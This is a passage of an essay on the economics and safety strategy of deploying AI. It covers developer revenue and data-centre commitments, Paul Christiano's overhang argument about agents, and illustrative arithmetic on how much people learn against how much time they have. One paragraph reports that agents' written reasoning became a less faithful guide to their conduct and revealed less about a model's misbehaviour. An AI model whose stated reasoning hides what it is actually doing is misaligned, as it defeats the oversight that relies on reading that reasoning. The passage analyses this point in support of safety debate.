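OpenAI's figures are less certain. Parekh put its revenue in November at about $70 billion a year, whereas Sharp (2026), in the investment newsletter *ANT and GOOG Smash OpenAI*, wrote that it had stalled at $50 billion over the previous two months. Both put its computing commitments at about $750 billion, more than ten times either revenue figure.

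The companies that build the data centres have committed even more. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to over $3 trillion in future spending by late October, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. They are spending up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. By an estimate that You and Bye cite, the whole generative AI market brings in nearly $200 billion a year, about a quarter of that $828 billion.

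This overstates how speculative the spending is, because data centres last for years and some of the money has nothing to do with AI. The totals also overlap with the developers' own commitments, since Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing from the same companies, so adding them together would count some spending twice. Still, it seems that current sales pay for most of Anthropic's research, while well over half of the computing on order across the industry depends on future sales.

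Expectations depend partly on deployment, however. Investors would hardly have put $110.8 billion into Anthropic in six months if it had kept Claude in a laboratory. The loop could also run backwards, because developers will have less money for successors if sales stop growing. Worries about AI spending contributed to a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100 in October, and Stanciuc notes a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the spending may never pay off.

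### The overhang argument

Some people think that holding back AI could make the eventual danger worse. Chips and knowledge could accumulate while nobody builds or releases the models they make possible. This unused potential is called an overhang. Someone would eventually use it all at once, they argue, and the sudden jump would leave people less prepared than a series of smaller steps.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a version of this argument in 2023 when defending the publication of information about what language models can do, particularly when built into agents. Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models but, he suggested, perhaps only millions on agents. He compared the neglected potential of agents to dry tinder. Once people noticed it, he argued, investment would rise sharply and progress would be very fast, so it might be better to use up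 the easy improvements early.

He guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow it by about half a day later. He also thought a day would be worth about twice as much later, because researchers could study models closer to the dangerous ones and governments would be paying more attention. The later slowdown would therefore gain 0.5 × 2 = 1 day in today's terms, which equals the day lost to the speed-up. This is roughly why he was ambivalent about accelerating agents. He was much more confident about publishing information, and made what he called a wild guess that its benefits were 5 to 10 times the harm from any acceleration.

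This gives limited support to wide deployment, because Christiano expected a speedup now to slow later progress only where investment had been unusually low. Averaged over everything that drives AI, he estimated no later slowdown, since speeding up everything by a day brings the outcome a day closer. He thought that more and better chips, which revenue from deployment now pays for, would make later progress considerably faster. He also thought that, by 2023, faster AI progress in general was harmful on balance.

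Critics replied that he was too hopeful about agents. He expected developers to build them from steps that people could understand, which would make them unusually safe. One critic instead expected developers to train agents on whole tasks by trial and error, and the agents' written reasoning to become a less faithful guide to what they were doing. Another thought that testing an agent was clearly useful if people would have built it anyway, but that building a better one nobody would otherwise have tried was much harder to justify. A third worried that publishing test results would encourage companies to compete for the highest score.

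Since then, investment in agents has caught up. You and Bye think coding agents crossed a critical threshold in late 2025, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If early investment had used up the easy gains, progress should by now be slower than it would otherwise have been. Progress has instead sped up, although nobody can observe how fast it would have been if companies had neglected agents until 2026. The critics were at least partly right about training and about written reasoning, which revealed less about misbehaviour in OpenAI's Astra model than before.

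Christiano's view of information has proved more accurate. He expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to be a major influence on policy, as it was with Claude Mythos Preview. But that model had only a limited release, so governments can get such evidence without the revenue and rivalry that come with hundreds of millions of users.

The size of any overhang depends on how many chips would exist without AI products. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year with wide deployment. If it would grow only 1.5-fold a year without it, a six-year hold would end in a jump of about 11-fold, equal to less than two years of growth with wide deployment. If it would grow threefold a year regardless, the jump would be 729-fold, equal to nearly five years of that growth. The first case seems closer to the truth today, because so much of the spending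 on chips is for AI. However, holding back models while continuing to build data centres would produce the kind of jump that Christiano feared.

### Learning rate and time available

Total learning is the yearly rate multiplied by the number of years. Suppose, again for illustration, that with little deployment people learn one unit a year and have six years before a dangerous successor arrives, which gives six units. If wide deployment doubles the rate but leaves only two years, they learn four units, a third less.

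| Release | Units learned per year | Years available | Total learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Wide, much faster progress | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wide, at the break-even point | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Wide, slightly faster progress | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Limited to chosen partners | 1.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Deployment increases total learning only if it raises the rate of learning by a larger factor than it shortens the time available. In this example, if deployment doubles the rate, it must leave more than three of the six years. If it leaves only two years, the rate must more than triple.

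The break-even point changes if people learn more in some years than in others. Suppose they learn w times as much in the last year before the successor as in an ordinary year, because that year's models resemble the successor most. Without wide deployment they learn 5 + w units, and with it they learn 2 × (1 + w). The two are equal when w is 3, so if w is greater than 3, people learn more with wide deployment even though it removes four years.

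Some preparation, however, doesn't speed up at all. A law that takes three years to draft, pass and put into force will be ready if stronger models arrive in six years but not if they arrive in two, no matter how quickly engineers learn from their users. The same is true of building a regulator or replacing insecure software across thousands of hospitals. Having less time therefore probably harms public control more than technical control.

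Nobody has measured how much deployment has shortened the time to stronger models. The evidence on funding suggests that the effect is substantial, but halving that time would require a very large effect, and developers would have found some investors without a mass-market product.

A single company can't add much time by holding back while its rivals continue. A slowdown by all the leading developers could add more while leaving present models in use. Amodei wanted developers to "make wise use of the time we gain" from such a slowdown (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). In the example with wide release and two years, a one-year delay would raise the total from four units back to six.
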